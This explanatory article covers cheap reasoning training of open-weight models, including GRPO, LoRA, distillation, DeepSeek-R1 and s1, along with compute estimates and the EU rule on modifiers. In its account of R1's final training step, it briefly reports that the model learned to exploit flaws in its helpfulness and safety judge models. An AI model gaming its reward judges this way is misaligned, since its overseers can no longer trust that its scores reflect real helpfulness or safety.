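# Cheap reasoning training on released AI models and the rules for those who modify them

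## What does a third party get when a model's weights are released?

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what text it produces. Training sets these numbers. Some developers keep the file private and sell access to the model. Others publish it, and a model whose weights anyone can download and train further is called a released, or open-weight, model. Since 2025, people other than the original developer (modifiers) have made released models much better at mathematics and programming, often for between a few dollars and a few thousand dollars. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models treat a modifier as the provider of a new model, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Whether the amount of computing is the right measure depends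 on how the cheap methods work.

When OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, third parties got a model with 116.8 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 240 years on a single chip. The download is 60.8 GiB, and the model runs on one chip with 80 GB of memory.

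*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer keeps everything else, such as the training data, private. Modifiers can usually manage without the rest, because further training starts from the weights and needs only new data. They can also start from a capable model, since the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put released models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

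### How a model gets its abilities

In pretraining, the first stage, a model with random weights goes through trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and predicts each next token. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the later stages, describes pretraining as the most compute-intensive part of building a language model. The resulting model has broad knowledge but only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions.

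Fine-tuning on examples uses nearly the same procedure as pretraining, but on a much smaller set of chosen texts, typically requests paired with good answers. In both stages, every token of the training text counts equally, whether it belongs to a crucial step or to filler, so the quality of the result depends on who chose the examples and how well.

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher model by training on its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions researchers who obtained highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a teacher, so it cannot directly surpass the best existing models. But it spreads their abilities to other models, even when their weights are secret, because the student needs only the teacher's text.

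All of these steps can start from a model at any stage. The base model is whatever model the modifier starts with, either a raw pretrained model or one its developer has already tuned, and which one it is affects how much the modifier appears to gain.

In this field, "reasoning" means that the model writes out long working, called a chain of thought, before it gives its answer. A model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so later steps can use intermediate results it has already written. Longer working can greatly improve accuracy. Users can set gpt-oss-120b to low, medium or high effort, and with the same weights, OpenAI measured scores of 50.4%, 80.0% and 92.5% at the three settings on the 2025 problems of the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. The smaller gpt-oss-20b can use more than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem on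 average.

A modifier can teach a model to work like this by distillation, with a reasoning model as the teacher. The alternative is reinforcement learning.

### One step of reasoning RL

Reasoning RL trains a model on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming tasks with automatic tests, without giving it worked solutions. The model writes several complete attempts at each problem, called rollouts, and a program scores them. The most common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

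Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and one of them reaches the right answer. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, a score relative to the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4, or about 0.43. The correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and the four advantages add to zero.

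Fine-tuning gives every token a weight of one, while GRPO weights each token by the advantage of its rollout. The update makes each token of the correct attempt more probable in its context, with strength 1.73, and each token of the three failed attempts less probable, with strength 0.58. This is crude, because it also reinforces any pointless detour in the correct attempt and penalizes sound opening steps in a failed attempt as much as the mistake that ruined it. Over many problems, though, steps that tend to lead to right answers become more probable.

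The updated model then generates new rollouts, and the cycle repeats. DeepSeek's original recipe used 64 rollouts per question and one update per round. GRPO also includes a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities drift from those of a reference copy. It caps how much any one token's change in probability can count, which matters when a recipe makes several updates from the same rollouts.

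If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Anyone modifying a model with reasoning RL therefore needs a base model that already solves the problem some of the time. If the model gets a problem right once in a hundred tries, a group of four rollouts contains a success about 4% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47%. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives too much weight to lucky successes. A single success among 64 rollouts gets an advantage of about 7.9, compared with just under 1 without the division. Some later recipes, including the one for the open model OLMo 3, drop the division for this reason, as Wang and colleagues describe.

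GRPO also needs less memory and computing than its predecessor, PPO. PPO trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt is going, while GRPO uses the group's average. In its first use, GRPO raised the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on worked solutions, from 82.9% to 88.2% on a set of school word problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems. The rewards in that case came from a trained scoring model, whereas DeepSeek-R1's core reasoning training relied on simple rules, such as whether the final answer matches the key.

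### Training a small addition

These methods can change all of a model's weights, but they don't have to. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones, called a LoRA adapter. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. For a frozen matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. In GPT-3, the paper's large example with 175 billion parameters, one such matrix can measure 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million numbers. With a rank of 4 (the width of the thin matrices), B and A together hold about 98,000.

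An adapter for GPT-3 took up 35 MB, against 350 GB for the model, and the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. Computation fell much less, because every training token still has to pass through the full model. Training speed on GPT-3 rose only from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second per chip. Training an adapter with a ten-thousandth of a model's parameters therefore takes much more than a ten-thousandth of the FLOP, so the adapter's size is a poor guide to how a compute rule would classify the modification.

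### Counting the computing

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and training compute is the number of FLOP used in training. The European Commission accepts two ways of estimating training compute and counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision.

The first way works from the model's design:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

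In its methods guide, *Estimation*, the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI models, explains where the 6 comes from. Running a token through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight, takes about twice as many, adding 4 more. For one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

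For a mixture-of-experts model, the compute estimate counts only the active parameters, those each token passes through. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Epoch AI estimates that its pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would make the estimate 18 times too high.

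The second way works from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Another of the Commission's examples is a language model that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. With a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation (the share of peak speed a chip achieves in practice) of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The weak point is utilisation, which Epoch AI says is typically 30% to 50% for large runs. At the same peak speed, the 2.1 million H100-hours used for gpt-oss-120b come to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 3.7 × 10^24 at 50%. The Commission asks for estimates accurate to within 30%, but an outsider who has to guess the utilisation can be off by more than that.

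### Measuring the gain

Most of the evidence on cheap reasoning training comes from a few sets of mathematics problems with short, checkable answers. GSM8K consists of word problems at the level of primary and lower secondary school. MATH is a collection of competition problems, and MATH-500 is a sample of 500 of them that researchers use to save time. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses both GSM8K and MATH-500. The AIME is the hardest of these sets. It has two papers a year with 15 questions each, so a score on "AIME 2025" is based on 30 problems, and each problem is worth more than three percentage points. Small differences in AIME scores mean little unless the researchers averaged over many attempts. All of these problems are public, and a model that was trained on them will score higher than its reasoning ability warrants.

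The usual score is pass@1, the chance that one attempt at a problem is correct, averaged over the problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem the model solves with probability p on each attempt, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@1 and pass@64 can rank models in opposite orders. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others scores 50% on both. A model that solves every problem one time in ten scores 10% on pass@1 and 99.9% on pass@64. The first is more useful to someone who wants an answer now. But the second produces a correct solution to nearly every problem within 64 attempts, so training it to choose better could greatly improve its pass@1 score without teaching it any new mathematics. Akgül and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning has a similar effect, raising pass@1 while the base model without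 this training scores higher on pass@k when k is large.

### What the modifier does not pay for

The formulas also explain why modifying a model takes so little compute compared with the original training. A modified model normally has the same number of parameters as its base model, so the parameters and the 6 cancel when the compute of the modification is divided by that of the original, leaving a ratio of tokens. The Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter example was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 1,000 worked answers of 8,000 tokens each would use 8 million tokens per pass over the data, about one four-hundred-thousandth as many. To reach a third of the original compute in one pass, the modifier would need about 140 million such answers. Reasoning RL uses far more tokens than this kind of fine-tuning, because the model has to write its own training material, but its total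 is compared with the same 3.3 trillion.

Pretraining also accounts for most of the success of later training. Epoch AI, writing about DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, judged that most of the difficulty was in having a good, cheap and fast base model. Reinforcement learning works much better on a strong base model because more of the model's first attempts succeed, which gives it more rewards to learn from. The original developer has already paid for the pretraining, and anyone who downloads the weights to modify them gets the benefit.

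A developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the models after release, and that the company would then have no way to add safeguards or revoke access. Anyone who still has a copy of an old model can also train it with methods that nobody had thought of when it was released.

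## How much computing turned DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model R1?

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Its benchmark scores were about level with those of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, and anyone could download its weights. Outsiders had to guess the training cost until September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A table in its supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, lists a total of 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000.

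DeepSeek was training its own model, so it was not a third-party modifier. But it had released V3's weights a month before R1, and anyone with 512 suitable chips could have taken the same steps.

R1's training started from V3-Base, the raw pretrained version of V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining V3-Base took 2.664 million GPU hours on H800 chips, which have the H100's peak speed but slower connections between chips. Based on the model's design, this pretraining used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

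### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying GRPO to V3-Base, without showing it any worked solutions. The prompt told the model only to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between markers. A rollout earned equal reward for a correct answer and for following this format. The problems came from mathematics, programming, science and logic.

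Each weight update used 512 rollouts, 16 for each of 32 questions, for a total of 5.3 million over 10,400 updates. DeepSeek capped each rollout at 32,768 tokens and doubled the cap after 8,200 updates, at which point both accuracy and rollout length jumped.

R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. On the MATH collection, accuracy on the easiest problems soon levelled off at 90% to 95%, and most of the later gain came from the hardest category, where accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The model also wrote longer answers and checked itself more, using words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" five to seven times as often.

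The gain is smaller when measured from the tuned V3 that DeepSeek offered to users, which scored 39.2% on the same test. That model is also an imperfect baseline, because DeepSeek had already distilled some reasoning into it from an early R1-series model.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one answer. The model was also weak on tasks where no program could check the result. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model obeys formatting instructions, while the tuned V3 scored 86.1%.

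### Four more steps to R1

To fix this, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it again in four steps.

1. It fine-tuned V3-Base on a starter set of a few thousand worked answers. R1-Zero had written the originals. DeepSeek kept the correct and readable ones, and human annotators and V3 rewrote them in a conversational first-person style. DeepSeek chose the style because users like it, and concedes that it may lead them to trust the model more than they should.
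2. It ran reasoning RL again, with an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent and slightly lowered coding scores.
3. It used the resulting model to write many answers, kept the correct ones, and added examples of writing, translation and other general tasks. The set came to about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on it, again from the beginning.
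4. It ran a last round of 1,700 RL updates. Only the final 400 included rewards from models trained to judge helpfulness and safety, because with longer training the model learned to exploit the judges' flaws.

The scores after each step show what that step contributed. ArenaHard, in the fourth column, uses another model to compare answers to open-ended requests. The last column is an estimated rating on Codeforces, a programming-contest site.

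| Model | AIME 2024, pass@1 | IF-Eval | ArenaHard | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3, tuned | 39.2 | 86.1 | 85.5 | 1134 |
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 | 1444 |
| After step 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 | 1534 |
| After step 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 1687 |
| After step 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 1746 |
| After step 4 (R1) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 | 2029 |

R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on the AIME. It scored lower on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). The extra steps mainly made answers more readable and improved programming and general usefulness, so a modifier who wanted only mathematics could have stopped at R1-Zero.

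In the first step, training on only a few thousand examples raised V3-Base's score on the AIME from 15.6% to 59.0%, without any reinforcement learning on that copy of the model. DeepSeek used the same effect when it distilled R1 into several much smaller models.

### The $294,000 bill

R1-Zero was trained on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. Training R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips, or 41,000 chip-hours, and producing the fine-tuning data took another 5,000. The total of 147,000 chip-hours comes to $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Some secondary accounts give the number of chips as 648, probably because the asterisk in "64*8" was dropped. With 648 chips, R1-Zero alone would have used 128,000 chip-hours, which does not match the 101,000 in the table.

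More than two thirds of the money went to training R1-Zero, which contributed only text to R1. R1 contains none of R1-Zero's weights because both fine-tuning steps started from V3-Base.

The figure covers the main training runs. Training V3, the base model, cost far more, about $5.6 million at the same hourly price, and that sum also excludes earlier research and experiments. The cost table for R1 omits salaries, annotators' pay, and DeepSeek's trials of its R1 methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used other chips.

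Experiments can cost more than the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. If R1 were typical, its full computing bill would be between $1.3 million and $3 million. This range is only a rough guide because the ratios are company-wide. A modifier who follows the published recipe can skip most of the experiments.

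Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* recounts media reports from January 2025 that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees of its R1 paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by those models, but acknowledged that V3-Base's web data contained many answers they had written. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, could not completely rule out the suspicion, but thought other laboratories' replications showed that the training method probably works without OpenAI's outputs.

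### An estimate from outside

Epoch AI had tried to work out the cost in early 2025 from the first version of the paper. For a recipe that uses each batch of rollouts for one update, its formula is:

RL compute ≈ updates × questions per update × rollouts per question × tokens per rollout × active parameters × 8

The factor is 8 instead of the usual 6 because V3's mechanism for looking back at earlier tokens needs unusually many operations on long texts.

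Epoch AI read the number of updates and the average response length off charts in the R1 paper. The paper does not give the batch size, so Epoch AI assumed the one used for DeepSeek's earlier mathematics model, 1,024 questions with 64 rollouts each. This gave about 2 trillion tokens and 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP for R1-Zero, which would have cost around $1 million if the chips worked as efficiently as in V3's pretraining. Epoch AI thought the later steps in training R1 might double this cost, but also that the batch could easily have been half as big, so it estimated about $1 million for all of R1. It considered the batch size its largest source of uncertainty.

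The batch size DeepSeek later disclosed was 128 times smaller than the one in Epoch AI's estimate. The table compares Epoch AI's inputs with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's column keeps Epoch AI's average of 4,000 tokens, and its FLOP figure comes from putting DeepSeek's settings into the same formula.

| R1-Zero's training | Epoch AI's estimate | DeepSeek's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 8,000 | 10,400 |
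| Questions per update | 1,024 | 32 |
| Rollouts per question | 64 | 16 |
| Tokens per rollout | 4,000 | 4,000 (assumed) |
| FLOP | 6.1 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^21 |
| Chip-hours | about 500,000 | 101,000 |

The FLOP estimate was therefore about a hundred times too high. If the average rollout was longer than assumed, the error would be smaller but would not disappear, because for most of the run rollouts were capped at only eight times the assumed average length.

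### Why the dollars were closer than the FLOP

Epoch AI's cost estimate for R1-Zero was only about five times too high, because a second error partly cancelled the first. Epoch AI assumed that the chips would reach 23% of their peak speed, as they did in V3's pretraining. H800s could perform about 5.5 × 10^23 low-precision operations in 101,000 GPU-hours at full speed, so if R1-Zero needed 6.3 × 10^21, they reached about 1% of their peak.

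The way DeepSeek organised the run probably explains much of this. In each round it generated 8,192 rollouts and split them into 16 batches, one per update, so the 10,400 updates took 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each. Training in each round cannot start until the slowest rollout finishes. At 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers, a rollout of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes, and many chips may have little to do by the end. DeepSeek's software also moves models in and out of the chips' memory between the phases of each round.

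Low utilisation is normal for reinforcement learning. To convert FLOP into dollars, Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix.

This makes chip-hours a poor basis for counting FLOP in reasoning RL. An outsider who knew R1-Zero's exact chip-hours and assumed the same 23% utilization as in V3's pretraining would estimate 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about twenty times the figure from the token count. The developer can look up how many tokens it generated and trained on. The disagreement could change the broad picture for a larger RL run on a smaller base model, but it doesn't here, since even Epoch AI's estimate is less than a fifth of V3's pretraining compute.

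### Reasoning RL after R1

DeepSeek has since spent more on post-training (all training after pretraining), relative to pretraining, than it did for R1. Tuning the original V3 took 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of its pretraining, and R1 took 147,000, or 5.5%. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) put the computing budget for post-training at more than 10% of the pretraining cost and argued that open models were lagging on hard tasks partly because their developers had spent too little on this stage. These percentages are shares of cost, and the shares of FLOP are probably lower because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently.

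Part of the increase comes from training several models to produce one. For V3.2, DeepSeek used large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) to train specialists in six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search. It then trained a single model on the specialists' answers and continued with thousands more RL updates. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it again trained specialists with GRPO but replaced the final mixed RL round with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities the specialists would give each token. Pretraining compute also grew to about three times V3's figure. The larger V4 model has 49 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

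OpenAI scaled up faster. It said it had used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, released four months earlier, and Epoch AI concluded that this almost certainly referred to the reasoning stage alone. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that companies were all still spending little on this stage but working to raise that to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Epoch AI calculated later that year that if compute for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it could match that of the largest training runs within about a year. Its growth would then have to slow to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole.

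Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning went through only 90 RL updates, which Epoch AI estimates took less than 0.01% of the pretraining compute. Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra from a model Meta had released, using 140,000 H100-hours for reasoning RL, nearly the same as R1's total. That was less than 1% of the original pretraining compute, because Meta had used about twelve times as much compute on its base model as DeepSeek had on V3. Both Microsoft and Nvidia had first fine-tuned their models on answers from stronger reasoning models, so they needed less reinforcement learning.

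## How can a model learn to reason from another model's worked answers?

DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on worked answers from its own models, but a modifier can use answers from any stronger model. The modifier can download that model's weights and generate the answers itself, or pay a company per answer, though some companies' terms restrict training on them.

Distilling reasoning takes four steps. The modifier collects problems, usually ones with known answers, and has the teacher write out its full working for each. The modifier then filters the results. DeepSeek, for example, removed wrong answers and any that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs. Modifiers also remove questions that overlap with the tests they plan to use. Finally, the modifier fine-tunes the student on what remains, so the student is trained to produce the working as well as the answer.

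Checking worked answers for correctness matters less than most training recipes imply. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Qwen family released by the Chinese company Alibaba, answer 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. It got 22,222 answers right and 25,778 wrong. The researchers fine-tuned some copies of several base models on only the right answers and other copies on only the wrong ones. Across five mathematics tests, training on the wrong answers produced 94.7% as much improvement as training on the right ones.

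The student models improved even on the problems whose wrong solutions they had trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of these problems before training, 34.6% after training on wrong solutions and 36.4% after training on right ones. A solution that ends in the wrong number can still break the problem into sensible steps and work through a long derivation, and the student seems to learn mostly that.

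### R1's six students

DeepSeek released six distilled models with R1. It built them from four Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. All were raw pretrained models except the largest Llama, which Meta had already tuned. DeepSeek fine-tuned each on the 800,000 or so examples it had made for the third step of R1's own training, so the teacher was, strictly speaking, an intermediate version of R1. The examples average about 5,400 tokens each, or 4.3 billion in total, and DeepSeek trained each model on the full set two or three times.

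The scores below come from *DeepSeek-R1*. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming-contest problems. "Vote of 64" means taking the most common answer from 64 attempts.

| Model | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, vote of 64 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4 | 80.0 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
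| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 86.7 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3 | 13.4 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

DeepSeek did not list the students' scores before distillation. A close substitute for the 32-billion-parameter student is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's tuned version of the same model. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports its scores as 26.7% on AIME 2024, 84.0% on MATH-500 and 49.0% on GPQA. By that comparison, distillation from R1 added about 46 points on the AIME and 13 on GPQA.

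The smallest student did much better than GPT-4o in mathematics and much worse in science and programming. The small models also had the widest gap between their scores from one attempt and from a vote among several attempts. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5% with one attempt and 83.3% with a vote, so on many problems it reached the right answer more often than any other answer, but not every time.

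### Imitation against reinforcement learning on the same model

DeepSeek also ran reasoning RL on the raw Qwen2.5-32B, with problems from mathematics, programming and science. The run lasted more than 10,000 updates of 512 rollouts each, or over 5 million rollouts. The resulting model scored lower than the distilled one on AIME 2024 (47.0% against 72.6%), MATH-500 (91.6% against 94.3%), GPQA (55.0% against 62.1%) and LiveCodeBench (40.2% against 57.2%).

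So imitation gave a better model with less training, since the distilled student needed only two or three passes over its 800,000 examples. Small models have particular trouble finding good reasoning on their own. In DeepSeek's early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, RL brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

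The comparison makes distillation look better than it is in one respect, because distillation requires R1 to exist already. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger RL runs. It also did not apply RL to the students after distillation, which it expected would have improved them substantially.

### s1: a thousand questions

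Muennighoff and colleagues, a group centred on Stanford University, set out to find how little data is needed for distillation. They began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. More than half came from an online collection of mathematics problems. Others came from science olympiads, law-school admission tests and the probability section of Stanford's doctoral exams in statistics. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking model wrote the working and the answer for each question.

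They then cut the pool down in three stages:

1. For quality, they dropped questions where the request to Google had failed or the text had formatting faults, which left 51,581.
2. For difficulty, they had two tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, try every question, and removed any that either model solved. This left 24,496.
3. For diversity, they had the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort the questions by subject. They repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question within it, favouring those with longer working, until they had 1,000 questions from 50 subjects. They had already taken 384 of these from sources they trusted enough to skip further filtering.

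They did not require Gemini's answers to be correct, and by their own grading only 53.6% of the final 1,000 were. This fits the later finding by Yu and colleagues that models learn nearly as well from wrong answers as from correct ones.

The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model that Alibaba had already tuned. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. The resulting model, s1-32B, scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 (up from 26.7%), 92.6% on MATH-500 (from 84.0%) and 56.6% on GPQA (from 49.0%).

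### Budget forcing

A reasoning model marks the point where its thinking ends and its answer begins. Budget forcing uses this marker to control how long the model thinks. To stop the model early, the software inserts the marker, and the model gives the best answer it has. To make it think longer, the software blocks the marker and adds "Wait" instead. In one example, s1 counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After the added "Wait", it goes through the word again and counts three.

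With four such extensions, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% to 56.7%. The model attempted each of the 30 problems once, so it went from 15 correct answers to 17. It used an average of 7,320 thinking tokens per problem at this setting. Further extensions didn't help, and too many sent the model into repetitive loops. The effect on MATH-500 was at most half a point.

Asking the model for a certain length worked badly. It could not keep to a token limit because it could not count tokens, and when the researchers limited the number of steps, it wrote longer steps. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, point out a weakness that budget forcing shares with every method that extends a single attempt. If the model misunderstands the problem early, it has to notice and fix the mistake within that attempt, whereas a method that samples several attempts can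 start again.

Thinking time alone does not explain s1's gain. Muennighoff and colleagues gave the original Qwen model up to 64 attempts per problem and took the most common answer, but it still did not match s1. DeepSeek found the same with GPT-4o, whose score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4% when it took the most common of 64 answers. Training on worked answers made the extra thinking tokens useful, because the model learned to build on its earlier work and correct it.

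### Which questions, and which teacher

To see whether their selection of training data mattered, Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same model on other sets. They capped thinking at about 30,000 tokens in these tests, so the scores differ slightly from those above. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the difference in AIME 2024 score from the model trained on s1's own set.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | Difference from s1's set | MATH-500 | GPQA |
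|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1's 1,000 questions | 50.0 | | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | −40 to −10 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | −13 to +20 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

The selection clearly helped on the AIME, where the evenly spread set did no better than the untrained model. The differences on the other tests are small. The interval for the full set is too wide to show whether training on 59 times as much data is better, worse or the same. Training on the full set took 394 chip-hours, compared with 7 for the selected set.

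Yu and colleagues found that variety hardly mattered in their tests. With roughly the same total number of worked answers, 500 problems answered 128 times each gave almost the same results as 16,000 problems answered 4 times each. The disagreement is most likely due to scale. They had tens of thousands of worked answers, and the choice of each one probably matters more when there are only 1,000. They also drew all their problems from a single mathematics collection, so they did not test variety across subjects.

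The choice of teacher had a larger effect than budget forcing. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues had DeepSeek's R1 answer the same 1,000 questions and trained the same Qwen model on the new answers. This version, s1.1, scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 50.0% on AIME 2025 without forced thinking, compared with 50.0% and 26.7% for the original s1. Adding "Wait" to s1.1 did not change either score. Training on answers from Claude 3.7, another strong model, produced a worse student than training on R1's answers, so a model's own ability is a poor guide to how well it teaches.

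### Other groups' results

Several groups distilled reasoning into versions of Qwen2.5-32B at about the same time. *LIMO* (2025) used 817 examples. The NovaSky team's Sky-T1 used 17,000 answers from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ, and the team advertised a training budget of $450. Bespoke Labs also used 17,000 examples, with R1 as the teacher. The table gives the scores that Muennighoff and colleagues collected. The scores for s1 and s1.1 are without forced thinking.

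| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0 | 26.7 | – | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3 | – | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 | – | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| LIMO | 817 | 56.3 | 44.6 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| R1's 32-billion student | 800,000 | 58.3 | 49.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

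Every group got a large gain on the AIME, so the effect does not depend on one team's methods. LIMO and s1.1 came close to R1's student with about a thousandth of the data.

That last comparison depends on whose numbers one uses. DeepSeek reported 72.6% on AIME 2024 for the student that scores 58.3% in this table. That 14-point difference is twice what budget forcing added to s1. Hariri and colleagues therefore argue that a score describes the whole set-up (the model, the prompt, the limit on thinking and the way of choosing an answer) and that researchers should report all of it. Muennighoff and colleagues also saw scores change between runs with identical settings, because a tiny numerical difference can change the rest of a long answer.

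By 2026, much smaller students were doing better than R1 had. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026), a student with 4 billion parameters scored 88.5% on AIME 2024 and 83.3% on AIME 2025, averaged over 64 attempts per problem. R1, with 37 billion active parameters, scored 79.8% on AIME 2024. The student also beat 32-billion-parameter models on several tests. Its small size makes it cheap to run but doesn't show how much it cost to train.

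### What $50 pays for

Headlines in early 2025 put the price of s1 at under $50, which is right for the final training run. The run used seven chip-hours, which cost $14 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips and less than $50 at any price up to about $7 an hour.

The teacher's answers cost extra. DeepSeek spent 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000, on producing about 800,000 examples, which is a little over one cent each. At that rate, s1's full pool of 59,000 answers would have cost about $700 and the 1,000 answers for s1.1 about $12. The training run and the teacher's answers for s1.1 would then cost less than $50 together. The research costs more because filtering by difficulty took about 100,000 attempts by the two Qwen models, which Claude then graded, and the comparison run on all 59,000 examples would have cost nearly $800 in chip time.

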